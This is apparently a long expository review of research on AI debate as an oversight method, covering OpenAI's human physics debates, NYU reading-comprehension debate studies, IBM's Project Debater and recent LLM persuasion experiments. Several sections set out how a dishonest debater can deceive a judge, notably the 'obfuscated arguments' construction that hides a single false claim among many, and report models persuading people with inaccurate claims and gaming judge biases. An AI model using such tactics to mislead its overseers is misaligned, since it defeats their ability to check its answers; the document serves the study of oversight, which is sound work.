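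Another fix changed the scoring of probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the liar says 99.99%. If the forecast closer to the outcome wins, the liar wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead scored debaters by how much the outcome favoured one forecast over the other. On a logarithmic scale, the liar gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it's false, so exaggerating loses the liar about 0.09 points on average.

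### Cross-examination

Narrowing the debate made vague language more useful to liars, because the judge now concentrated on one small part of the argument. Barnes and colleagues illustrated this with a liar who claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The liar could say that three of them are no larger than 5 and two are "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, both counts are right, but adding them counts 5 twice. If it doesn't, the second count is wrong, because 7 is the only prime between 5 and 10. The liar can wait to see whether the honest debater attacks the count or the addition, and then choose the meaning that avoids the attack.

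The same thing happened in a real debate about an iceberg with an air bubble. The liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. The displacement of the remaining ice does increase, but the water would spill only if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, which it doesn't. The honest debater had very little space to explain this, and attempts to explain it didn't reliably work.

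The team's answer was *cross-examination*. The honest debater can question a copy of the dishonest debater as it was when it wrote the claim, asking, for example, "Does 'between' include 5?" The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack. The honest debater then attacks the addition if the copy says yes, or the count if it says no. If the copy answers at random, the honest debater can ask again, up to about ten times, and show the judge a contradiction.

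With a model, this means running it again on the earlier part of the transcript. The team had to improvise a substitute for human debaters. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters went back to the disputed phrase and replayed the debate from there. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever. The researchers also designed a version with two-person teams, in which a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the question, but they hadn't tested it when they published *Writeup*.

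In theory, with perfect debaters, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. In training, however, a debater gains by staying consistent with its own earlier copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues thought this game had no equilibrium and might make training unstable.

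### Recruiting judges and liars

The researchers wanted judges who could reason well but didn't know the physics. Workers from another recruitment site, Positly, had often judged poorly, apparently because they were inattentive or weak at critical reasoning. Barnes and Christiano gave candidates a short test and accepted only those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

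Skilled dishonest debaters were harder to find. In August 2020, Barnes advertised for people who were good at physics, were "very good at argumentation and deception" and believed that a dishonest strategy could beat the rules. She planned to start with a few, then recruit more or offer prizes if they didn't find a way to win. Their opponents would be trained honest debaters, who earned $30 an hour and ideally worked at least five hours a week for two months. Pay for the minimum hours came to about $1,200 per person. The judges would have five minutes to read the final round.

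This was a serious attempt to answer Irving and Askell's question about the winning strategy. But neither *Writeup* nor *Debate update* reports how often the judges were right, so we can't tell how well people judge or how close the team came to 90%. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work, and described it as fiddling around with people who pretended to be models.

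### Arguments with a hidden flaw

By then the team had found a dishonest tactic that no rule change could fix. Barnes had encountered an early form of it while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that without friction it would squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest debater could cite Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure. The pressure seemed to differ between the pipes, so water should squirt further from the one with higher pressure. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't identify the faulty step.

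This is the *obfuscated arguments problem* from the theory of debate, arising in an ordinary physics question. A judge might learn to distrust a dishonest debater whose argument relies on the factors of a huge number, but Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct less suspicious arguments for every physics question they had studied. They also gave a version in pure logic that shows how the flaw stays hidden.

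Suppose the liar wants to prove a false statement F. The liar picks an unrelated statement A that neither debater can settle and that both consider 50% likely, then claims that A is true and that "if A, then F". If A is false, the first claim is wrong. If A is true, the second claim is wrong, because F is false. Neither debater knows whether A is true, so neither knows which claim is wrong.

To defend these claims, the liar adds two more unsettled statements, B and C, and makes four new claims:

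1. If B, then A.
2. If claim 1 is true, then A.
3. If C, then "if A, then F".
4. If claim 3 is true, then "if A, then F".

Claims 1 and 2 together prove A, and claims 3 and 4 together prove "if A, then F". The logic is valid, so if all four were true, F would be true as well. Exactly one of them is false:

| If A is | and | the only false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | 1 |
| False | B is false | 2 |
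| True | C is true | 3 |
| True | C is false | 4 |

The honest debater knows that F is false, so they know one of the claims is wrong, but they have only a one in four chance of picking it. Each further round of splitting doubles the number of claims, but only one is still false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims. The honest debater must pick one for the judge to check, and will almost always pick a true one.

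In a physics debate, the liar looks for a supporting claim that an honest debater could plausibly make. The claim should probably be true if the liar's answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar then argues for the claim, argues that it implies the answer, and repeats the process for each of those two arguments. Eventually the liar either is defending something true or has collected so many unchallenged false claims that the wrong answer is easy to support.

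If the judge let an honest debater win by saying "there's a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it", a liar could win by saying the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater defends and the other disputes, and almost every step the judge checks turns out to be right. An experienced physicist may sense that an argument is suspicious because it's messier than it needs to be, but that sense comes from having solved many problems and is hard to turn into steps that a layperson can check.

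Honest arguments also became long. Barnes and Christiano began to write some out in full, and each argument had about 30 claims before it was half finished. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect of a judge.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random parts of it would probably reveal a flaw if it had one. The argument must either be small enough to search or so robust that it fails only if it contains many mistakes. If it's small enough to search, the debaters could write out all of it and have a model check every step, so debate adds little. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

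The logical example is sound, but the evidence for physics is much weaker. Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that liars could do this. The researchers had written some of these arguments, looked them over and judged that a practised debater could get good at making them, but they hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Even so, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) called the problem an area of active research, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposed new rules that address it under certain stability assumptions.

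### What was left for training

OpenAI's human debates helped the team find bad rules before anyone trained a model on them. They gave later researchers a list of dishonest tactics, rules to answer most of them, and a way to screen judges. They were much less useful as a source of training data. The team kept changing the rules between debates, so even a complete set of transcripts would have mixed debates held under different rules. One reader of *Debate update* asked Barnes and Christiano to release the questions and arguments for further research, and nobody replied in the comments.

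The debates were also designed to have an honest side, and Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater never lied or misled them. This assumption was reasonable for testing whether complete honesty wins, but two untrained models might both make false claims. The researchers worried that verdicts under this assumption might not reward a model for lying a little less, which would make honesty hard to learn gradually. One commenter expected judges to catch the more frequent liar first, so that training would reward lying less. Human debates couldn't settle this, because no model was learning from the verdicts.

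Barnes had stopped working on debate by the time Filan interviewed her in April 2021. Larger collections of human debates followed in 2022 and 2023.

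## Human debates about hidden texts, 2022 to 2023

After OpenAI's physics debates, researchers at New York University (NYU) chose reading comprehension as a task because they could run many debates under fixed rules and count how often the judge was right. The debaters read a long story and argued about a question on it, while the judge saw the story only briefly or not at all. In two studies from 2022, the arguments didn't make judges more accurate. In a third, from 2023, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

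### Why hide a story

The questions come from *QuALITY*, a dataset by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). They hired writers to read texts, mostly old science fiction, averaging about 5,000 words and punctuation marks, and to write multiple-choice questions about them. Five other people then tried each question with only 45 seconds to search the text. A question counted as hard if most of them got it wrong but most people with unlimited time got it right. The dataset has 6,737 questions, about half of them hard, and each question cost $9.10 to produce.

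Debate is meant for models that know more than their judges, and hiding the story from the judge gives ordinary people that advantage when they debate. The setup also meets most of Irving and Askell's requirements for a debate task. The experimenters know the answer, careful readers have picked out the most tempting wrong option, the story is too long to paste into a debate, and the judge can check some facts because the software confirms that quotes are genuine.

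The substitution is imperfect, though, because someone who has read the story has more facts than the judge but doesn't necessarily reason any better. A well-chosen quote can supply a missing fact, but it's less clear what would help a judge who has every line of a proof and can't follow it. Carro and colleagues relay a similar objection from earlier work, that verified quotes and privileged access limit how well these experiments can test the advantages theory predicts for debate.

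### Arguments added to quotes

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) began with one speech per side. Fourteen freelance writers argued for assigned answers in up to 500 characters, adding one to three quotes. They wrote the two arguments on each question independently, so neither rebutted the other.

The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers. They had 90 seconds per question and, unlike the judges in the 2023 study, could search the story during that time. Some saw only the story, some also saw quotes from both sides, and some saw the story, quotes and arguments. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and careful readers had judged it the best decoy. On those questions, quotes raised judges' accuracy from 68.0% with the story alone to 73.3%, but adding arguments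 did not raise it further (71.7%).

The 90-second limit was probably too short for a fair test of the arguments. In a later pilot without a time limit, good judges spent a median of 73 seconds on the first round of material, before they had seen any of the story. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, often after being misled.

The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), gave judges more time and added rebuttals. Freelance writers each wrote a reply to an existing argument. The researchers hired 32 judges and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. Judges had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain.

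| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotes | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Story, quotes, arguments and replies | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

When the researchers paid judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, 66.7% of judgments were right without arguments and 64.7% with them, a difference that was not significant.

Poor writing doesn't seem to be the reason. The researchers rated samples of the arguments and replies, and every average was above 7 out of 10. About nine in ten replies clearly addressed the argument they were answering. Some of the questions were a problem, however, because both answers could be defensible, such as when a question asked about a story's mood.

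These verdicts would have been a poor training reward. If judges decide about equally well with or without the speeches, a debater has little to gain from arguing better. In the one-turn study, judges were also 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for each extra quote attached to it, and 1.2 points more likely for every ten extra words of argument. A model trained on such verdicts could learn to pad its speeches.

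### A judge who sees only quotes

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let the judge read the story at all. They recruited 19 people, who served as both debaters and judges: 12 undergraduates from NYU's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument.

One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. They wrote their opening speeches at the same time and then took turns. Each speech could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotes from the story. After each round, the judge could ask questions. The judge also gave each answer a probability and decided whether to continue. The judge saw a round's speeches only after both debaters had finished, because the debater defending the wrong answer often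 took longer to write.

If the judge finally gave the correct answer a probability of *p*, after choosing to continue *t* times, the judge's score was:

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

Before the length penalty, a judge scores 0 for being certain of the right answer, −1 for an even split, and about −3.3 for putting 90% on the wrong answer. A judge who is 90% sure should continue if another round would raise that to 92%. Each debater scored log₂ of the judge's final probability for their side, with no length penalty. Unlike the rewards *r* and 1 − *r*, these scores don't add up to a constant. When the judge's probability for the winning side rises from 90% to 99%, the winner gains 0.14 points and the loser drops 3.3, so being exposed greatly lowers a debater's score.

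One debate was about a Cold War spy story in which a Russian agent, Pashkov, sells small arms to Cubans. The judge had to decide whether Pashkov wanted scapegoats for his own plan or wanted to cause trouble for the Americans. At first the judge gave the second answer a 70% probability, believing that the quotes from the debater arguing for scapegoats hadn't mentioned weapons. That debater pointed out that they had, then quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' stolen invoice in a stolen car. The judge then gave 99% to the scapegoat answer, which was correct. In a consultancy on the same question, a consultant arguing for the wrong answer persuaded the judge.

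Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates took 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies 4.0. Michael and colleagues estimated that a perfect judge would be right about 92.5% of the time, because some questions were flawed. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that was not significant.

The result for human debaters is encouraging but fragile. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if debate and consultancy were equally good, was 0.04. Each condition had only about 25 wrong verdicts, and by a standard test, two more wrong debate verdicts would have raised the p-value above the usual limit of 0.05. The researchers didn't introduce consultancy until June, four months after data collection began, so participants had much more practice with debates. A check that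 allowed for differences between individual judges still gave a p-value of 0.049, but it couldn't remove the effect of practice.

Consultancy is also a harsh comparison, which Michael and colleagues intended as a worst case of ordinary training on ratings. Human consultants who had to defend the wrong answer deceived the judge in 40% of cases. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) argues that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse can make the comparison artificially weak.

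### Why the results differ

The 2023 study gives several reasons why its debates helped when the earlier ones hadn't: the 2023 debates could continue for as long as the judge wanted, the judge could ask questions, and the judge couldn't read the story. The debaters' skill is another possible reason. All of these differed between the studies, and no experiment varied them one at a time.

Length alone is a weak explanation, since an average of 2.7 rounds isn't much more than two. Michael and colleagues argue more convincingly that a liar has to be more careful when there might always be another round, but they didn't compare their debates with ones of fixed length. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in debates came after a single round, but this means little without knowing how often judges who stopped that early were right. Arnesen and colleagues later found that a model judge was no more accurate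 after two turns than after one, although their debaters were models too.

The case for letting judges ask questions comes mainly from pilot debates. When the judge stayed silent, debaters repeated old disputes and nobody cleared up the judge's basic confusions. Letting judges ask questions may well have improved the debates, but judges could question consultants too, so it doesn't explain why debate beat consultancy. In preliminary tests with models, Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect from judge questions.

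The effect of the debaters' skill is hard to separate from the other differences between the 2022 and 2023 studies. The 2023 debate team was experienced, but the researchers had also been selective in 2022, when they chose 14 of 112 freelance applicants for the one-turn study and paid them bonuses for persuading judges. In 46% of the 2023 debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater hadn't made good use of important evidence in the story.

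The hidden story and the choice of comparison probably explain more of the difference. In 2022, judges who read no arguments could still search the story and see both sides' quotes, and they were right about three quarters of the time. In 2023, judges began close to 50–50 and relied on the debaters for all their information about the story.

| | 2022 studies | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds, then up to 5 minutes | Only through quotes |
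| Main comparison | Both sides' quotes, no arguments | One side's quotes and arguments |
| What debate added | Arguments | An opponent, with the opponent's quotes |

These experiments therefore address different questions, and their results are compatible. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent would have quoted it. A judge given both sides' quotes and no speeches might have done as well as the debate judges, but the 2023 study did not test this.

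Later work with machine debaters suggests that some of the gains on QuALITY come from finding evidence and not from better checking of arguments, a view Elasky and colleagues share. Arnesen and colleagues found that their judge model was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% with two opposing consultants who never saw each other's speeches, and 77% with a debate. In a survey for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), 13 of 16 human judges said they relied mostly on quotes.

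Some evidence suggests that debate does more than find quotes. Debates used only 61% as much quoted text as consultancies, yet their judges did better. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when an informed opponent fails to refute it, so debaters need less proof. Irving and colleagues had hoped for this effect in 2018, but showing the judge the right few lines from each side could produce the same results.

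Obfuscated arguments, which had stopped OpenAI's team, caused little trouble in the 2023 debates. This is only mildly reassuring, because debaters can often settle a dispute about a story by quoting it.

### What the data cost

The one-turn study was the cheapest source of human speeches. It produced 2,944 arguments about 112 stories. Writers spent about an hour on each story, or roughly four minutes per argument. They earned $18 per story plus an average bonus of $7.43, or about $1.80 per argument. The bonus was $0.10 for each judge they persuaded of a correct answer and $0.50 for each judge they persuaded of a wrong one, which paid more because lying was harder. Judges earned $0.15 per question, plus $0.40 if they were right. Two arguments and three verdicts therefore cost about $5, on top of the $9.10 for the question. Replies in the two-turn study cost about $2 each.

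Full debates took far more organising. Two people had to read a story of about 28,000 characters, which took perhaps 20 minutes, and then write several speeches each. The judge couldn't have read the story, and nobody could judge two questions about the same one. The researchers paid everyone by the hour, whatever their score, and used leaderboards to encourage them to win. Participants could take their turns at any time, so a debate might stretch over days, and in the one about Pashkov the judge apologises for a misreading made "last week".

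The team collected about five human debates a week from February to August 2023, and took nearly a year to get from the first pilots to final results. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that debate would probably need many people in the loop and as much investment as companies already put into training on human ratings. By that standard, 154 debates is a very small dataset.

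### What the transcripts can teach

Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) released the data as *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*. Each transcript contains the question, both answers, the speeches with their verified quotes, and the judge's comments. It also records the judge's probabilities after every round, so readers can see which speeches changed the judge's mind. After each debate, participants filled in a form explaining the outcome and rating aspects such as evidence, clarity and how well the debaters answered each other.

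A model that imitates these speeches can learn to put the claim first, quote the lines that support it, answer the judge's question, and attack the opponent's reading of a quote. It will also learn the students' habits, such as writing "Judge are u serious?" Because the students were assigned sides, half of the speeches defend a wrong answer, so the model learns to argue for falsehoods too. A trainer who wanted only honest speeches would have to discard that half of an already small collection.

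The verdicts can teach a judge model what people find convincing. Without being told to, the NYU judges asked for longer quotes when a short one looked selective, and usually turned against a debater caught in an obvious lie. But they were also guessing which answer the question writer had marked as correct, which depends partly on knowing what mistakes question writers make. A judge model could learn this too, but it would be of little use elsewhere.

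The judges' probabilities need correcting before anyone uses them as rewards. When debate judges were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. If they had picked the same sides but always claimed to be 84% sure, their average score would have been about −0.63 before the penalty for length. It was about −0.8 because they were sometimes very confident and wrong.

Cleaning the human transcripts can't add examples of mistakes that people don't make. Only 3% of the text that human debaters quoted was text they had already quoted, compared with 35% for GPT-4 under the same rules. The human transcripts therefore contain very few examples of a debater who keeps repeating a quote, an opponent who points this out, or a judge who marks it down. A model trained only on them could easily repeat itself and would have almost no practice noticing when its opponent did. Arnesen and colleagues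 later trained a model to imitate 564 speeches from 97 of the human debates, but they still had to have it debate itself to get examples of its own mistakes.

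## Machines against human debaters

A person debating a model can find and attack mistakes that don't appear in transcripts of human debates. Researchers have staged such debates since 2018, mostly to see whether the machine could win. IBM trained the parts of its Project Debater system on recorded human speeches and labels from paid annotators. Later teams prompted existing language models. None of these teams trained a debater on the verdicts from these debates.

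### IBM's public debates

IBM started work on Project Debater in 2012, aiming to debate a human champion live. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes the format as a simplified version of university debating. Both sides learn the topic 15 minutes before the start. Each then gives a four-minute opening speech, a four-minute second speech and a two-minute summary. The audience votes before and after the debate, and the side that gains more votes wins.

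The first public debates took place in San Francisco in June 2018, before an audience of mostly journalists. Noa Ovadia, Israel's 2016 national champion, argued against government subsidies for space exploration, and Dan Zafrir, another Israeli debater, argued against wider use of telemedicine. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli debate champs beat computer, just barely*, the audience preferred both humans' delivery but learned more from the machine. At least nine people adopted the machine's view on telemedicine.

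Accounts of these debates disagree about who won. The Irish Times headline, *Man 1, machine 1*, reported a draw. Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* reports one win and one near tie for the machine, while according to a 2021 press summary on Nature Asia, it had yet to win a debate. To use that evening's results as a reward, a trainer would first have to decide which of the audience's opinions to count.

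The best-known debate followed in February 2019, before about 800 people. Project Debater argued that governments should subsidise preschools. Its opponent was Harish Natarajan, who had won the European championship in 2012 and reached the world final in 2016. Natarajan won because support for subsidies fell from 79% to 62% and opposition rose from 13% to 30%, according to The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019). Only 416 people voted both before and after the debate, according to Government Technology's *Human Bests IBM's Project Debater AI in Public Showdown*.

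The rule favoured Natarajan because he had far more people left to persuade. Slonim and colleagues point out that the machine could win over at most 21% of the audience, while he could win over 87%. If each debater had persuaded one in five of the people who weren't already on their side, the vote would have ended at about 67% for and 28% against, close to the real result, and Natarajan would still have won.

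The vote also gives a trainer two conflicting signals. Using it to reward the debaters would favour Natarajan, who changed more minds, but using it to label the answer would favour subsidies, which 62% of the audience still supported. Neither signal shows whether subsidies are a good idea, and the question has no known correct answer to check them against. Carville and Kahn (2019) reported in *IBM's AI 'Miss Debater' Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion* that the audience also thought the machine had done more to enrich their knowledge than Natarajan had.

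IBM changed the format in November 2019 for a debate at the Cambridge Union on whether AI will do more harm than good. Mitchell's *Debating with Robots* describes two teams, each with one machine and two people. Project Debater gave the opening speech for both sides, using some 1,100 short arguments submitted online by the public. The event demonstrated a machine helping people more than a machine debating them. A vote on a mixed team would be a poor reward for the machine because the vote also depends on its two human teammates.

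### The speeches and labels behind Project Debater

Slonim and colleagues thought it implausible that one model could learn the whole task. A debate often has no clear winner to supply a reward, and it has too many possible moves for the search methods that work in chess and Go. They also thought a machine was unlikely to win with a strategy people couldn't follow, since people were voting. Finally, there weren't enough recorded debates to train on.

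They therefore divided the work among four modules. The first searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence. The second held general arguments that people had written or edited, such as the argument that bans create black markets. The third predicted what the opponent might claim, checked the opponent's speech for those claims and looked up replies. The fourth arranged the material into speeches using fixed rules and templates.

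IBM built a collection of 3,685 recorded speeches by human debaters to teach a machine to recognise and answer an argument. *Out of the Echo Chamber* (Orbach, Bilu and colleagues, 2020) describes the process. A professional debater read background material on a topic for ten minutes, then recorded a four-minute speech in favour. Another debater listened to the speech and usually recorded a reply. People corrected the transcript of every speech by hand.

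This procedure shows which speech answers which without extra labeling, so the researchers could test whether a program can pick the true reply out of several speeches on the same topic. Experts picked correctly 86% of the time, crowd workers 49%, and all the programs did worse than the experts. But the debaters recorded only one exchange at a time, and nobody judged who had won.

For *Towards Effective Rebuttal* (2019), annotators went through 400 recorded speeches and marked which claims from IBM's newspaper search each speaker had made. *A Dataset of General-Purpose Rebuttal* (2019) covers 200 speeches by 14 speakers, with labels for claims from an online debate guide. For the newspaper search itself, Ein-Dor, Shnarch and colleagues had people label sentences in repeated rounds, and chose the sentences whose labels would most improve the top results (*Corpus Wide Argument Mining*, 2019).

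IBM's researchers also collected ratings of short arguments. For *A Large-Scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues gathered 30,497 arguments, and ten people rated each one. According to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, raters were asked whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument as it is in a speech, whatever their own opinion. For *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, annotators chose the better argument in each of 14,000 pairs. These comparisons resemble the preference pairs that trainers now use, except that the arguments didn't come from the same point in a debate. Both sets of labels measure how useful an argument is to a speaker, so a false argument can score well if it sounds good.

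Across 78 topics, only about 14% of Project Debater's words were replies to its opponent or phrases introducing them. Mined arguments made up 42%, general arguments 27% and stock phrases 18%. Debate as a training method relies on each side exposing the other's errors, so a debater like this would give a judge little help, however good its own case was.

### A recorded opponent

IBM couldn't hold a public debate every time it wanted to test the system, so it used recordings of people. For each of 78 topics, annotators read an opening speech by the machine, a human expert's speech on the other side, and the machine's reply. The expert had recorded that speech earlier in answer to another person, without hearing the machine. Twenty annotators then rated how strongly they agreed that the first speaker was debating decently. The average rating was at least 4 out of 5 on 50 of the topics.

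Recordings save human time because one speech can be reused in any number of tests. But an opponent who recorded a speech in advance can't point out that the machine has misunderstood the topic. When the topic was whether to increase artificial insemination, for instance, Project Debater brought in arguments about livestock. A live opponent would probably have attacked that mistake.

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used some of the crowd's ratings to test language models as judges. Fifteen people had rated each opening speech in another of IBM's comparisons, and 23 models rated 631 of the same speeches for the paper. The stronger models mostly ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to speeches by older programs. Qwen-2.5-72B gave speeches by GPT-2, a 2019 model, about 1.5 out of 5, almost two points less than people had. The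 best judge models also rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of IBM's human experts. A judge can therefore rank speeches well and still give scores that would be misleading as rewards.

### Language models take the machine's seat

By 2024, language models could take part in a whole debate without hand-built modules for each task. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, tested Agent4Debate, a system in which one copy of a language model searches the web, another plans, a third writes the speech and a fourth reviews it. They tried seven models in these roles and did no additional training.

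Ten people with two to four years of debate training debated a machine on 66 topics from Chinese competitions. They knew they were facing a machine and had one to three days to prepare for each topic. They spoke aloud, software transcribed their speeches, and they read the machine's replies as text. Three experienced debate judges voted on each debate. Separately, Debatrix, a judging program running on GPT-4o-mini, gave three verdicts.

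Only 30 of the paper's 200 debates set Agent4Debate against a person. Each judge or run of the program gave one point for a win or half a point to each side for a tie, so the two sides shared three points per debate.

| | Agent4Debate | Human debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 1.78 | 1.22 |
| Debatrix, overall | 2.58 | 0.42 |
| Debatrix, use of sources | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| Debatrix, language | 3.00 | 0.00 |

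Human judges gave the machine 59% of the points, while Debatrix, the automated judge, gave it 86%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Debatrix marked the human debaters down for spoken mannerisms, transcription errors and not citing sources aloud. If so, a model trained with Debatrix's verdicts as rewards would have earned much of its reward just for writing clean text.

Zhang and colleagues also ranked ten competitors, counting all the human debaters as one, by Elo rating, which estimates strength from wins and losses. People ranked fourth with human judges and ninth with Debatrix. In the human judges' ranking, the best version of Agent4Debate led people by 34 points, which on the usual chess scale would give it about a 55% chance of winning a debate against them. This supports the researchers' claim that the system was comparable to these debaters, though 30 debates spread over seven models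 are too few to show much about any one model.

*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, a system built for American policy debate, a school and college format in which teams read out long quotations as evidence. The system draws on more than three million quotations that people had prepared for tournaments. A person can replace either team or give a single speech as the machine's teammate.

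The researchers' 20 test rounds didn't use that feature. In half, DeepDebater attacked an opening case a person had written, and in the other half it defended its own case against a human-written attack. As in IBM's tests, the people who wrote the human text weren't there to respond. A Gemini model judged that DeepDebater had won 17 of the 20 rounds.

Other judge models gave similar results on the same transcripts. Claude gave DeepDebater 80% of the rounds, and Roush and colleagues report 83% for GPT-4.1, although that percentage isn't possible with 20 rounds that each have a winner. The judge models could still share a bias, and Gemini often cited the density of the system's evidence as a reason for its verdicts. In a separate test, five experienced coaches rated three arguments by the machine and three by people, without knowing who had written them. The machine's arguments scored 4.32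 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for the people's. These ratings are better evidence that the machine's arguments were good, but the coaches weren't judging a debate.

### Persuading people in separate conversations

The largest comparison of human and machine persuaders, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Each participant rated a British policy proposal, chatted with a person or a model arguing for it, and rated it again. Nobody argued the other side, so the set-up is closer to consultancy than to debate.

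The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points out of 100, compared with a chat unrelated to politics. The models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A model raised donations by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

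The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They replied almost instantly with 294 words, while the human debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, the models lost their lead over debaters who had practised against the AI. These limits also cut the number of factual claims a model made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

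The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with a change of opinion. Participants were also almost unable to notice falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. The experiment didn't include an opponent who might have pointed out the errors. Training a model on these changes of opinion would reward it for making more claims but do little to reward checking them.

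Among the people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Rewarding a model for its effect right after the conversation would therefore mostly reward a change that didn't last.

None of the main verdicts in these contests depended on a known correct answer.

| Contest | Human side | Who judged | What the verdict measured |
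|---|---|---|---|
| Project Debater, public debates | Live champions | The audience | Change of opinion |
| Project Debater, 78 topics | Recorded speeches | Paid annotators | Whether the machine debated decently |
| Agent4Debate | Live debaters | Debate judges and a model | Who debated better |
| DeepDebater | Written cases | Models | Who debated better under policy debate's conventions |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Live persuaders, in separate conversations | The person they spoke to | Change of opinion, or money given |

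The results show that machines can now match or beat skilled people at arguing in text, but not that a judge gets closer to the truth by watching a machine argue with a person. Testing that would require human–machine debates on questions with known answers, like the debates the New York University team ran between humans.

### What this pairing offers a trainer

No published study appears to have trained a debater by reinforcement learning against live human debaters. Related work uses simulations instead of people. *ToMAP* (2025), for example, trained a persuader by reinforcement learning in simulated three-turn conversations. The main reward was based on how far the persuader had changed the other side's mind, and the trainers added a penalty because the model kept repeating itself.

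The cost of human opponents probably explains much of this gap. Hackenburg and colleagues paid elite debaters £30 an hour, plus an average bonus of about £8.50 per conversation. A typical 14-minute conversation therefore cost roughly £15, not counting preparation or waiting time. Ten thousand such conversations would cost more than £150,000 and provide on-policy speeches for only one side.

Training against human debaters is also slow, because the model changes after every update and needs new debates. The New York University team completed about five human debates a week. At that pace, collecting a batch of 64 for a single update would take about three months. A company could hire many more people, but it would still have to wait for them to read, think and type. It could also reuse recorded human speeches, as IBM did, but then the opponent couldn't react.

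Human debaters can add a different way of thinking. In self-play, two copies of a model may both overlook the same objection, and neither loses for it. Natarajan repeatedly argued that governments have limited budgets, and according to TechTarget, Project Debater largely failed to answer. Sarah Partlow-Lefèvre, a university debate director, told Inside Higher Ed that the machine had compiled the information "but didn't know how to use it". A developer who noticed such a gap could put the same objection to every later version of the model without needing Natarajan again.

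It's less clear whether people can still find gaps like this in current models. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of their elite debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, a change that could be due to chance. But they were learning to persuade a third person, so the study didn't test whether they could expose the machine's errors.

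The coaching tool nearly produced preference pairs, because it showed a human message and a machine message for the same point in a conversation, but only the human message had a known result. To label the pair, the researchers would have had to continue the conversation from the machine's message too, and a participant who has already changed their mind can't restart from their earlier view. The UK AI Security Institute's policy was to withhold most of the transcripts, partly because others could use the transcripts and their results to train persuasive models.

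Human debaters' habits can also distort the judge's verdicts. If slow or hesitant replies give a human liar away, as Irving and Askell feared, the machine is rewarded for winning even though it did nothing to expose the lie. Suppose a judge catches human liars 90% of the time but machine liars, which lack these signs, only 60% of the time. If each side lies equally often, the judge is right 75% of the time overall but catches only 60% of the machine's lies, which are the ones training is supposed to discourage.

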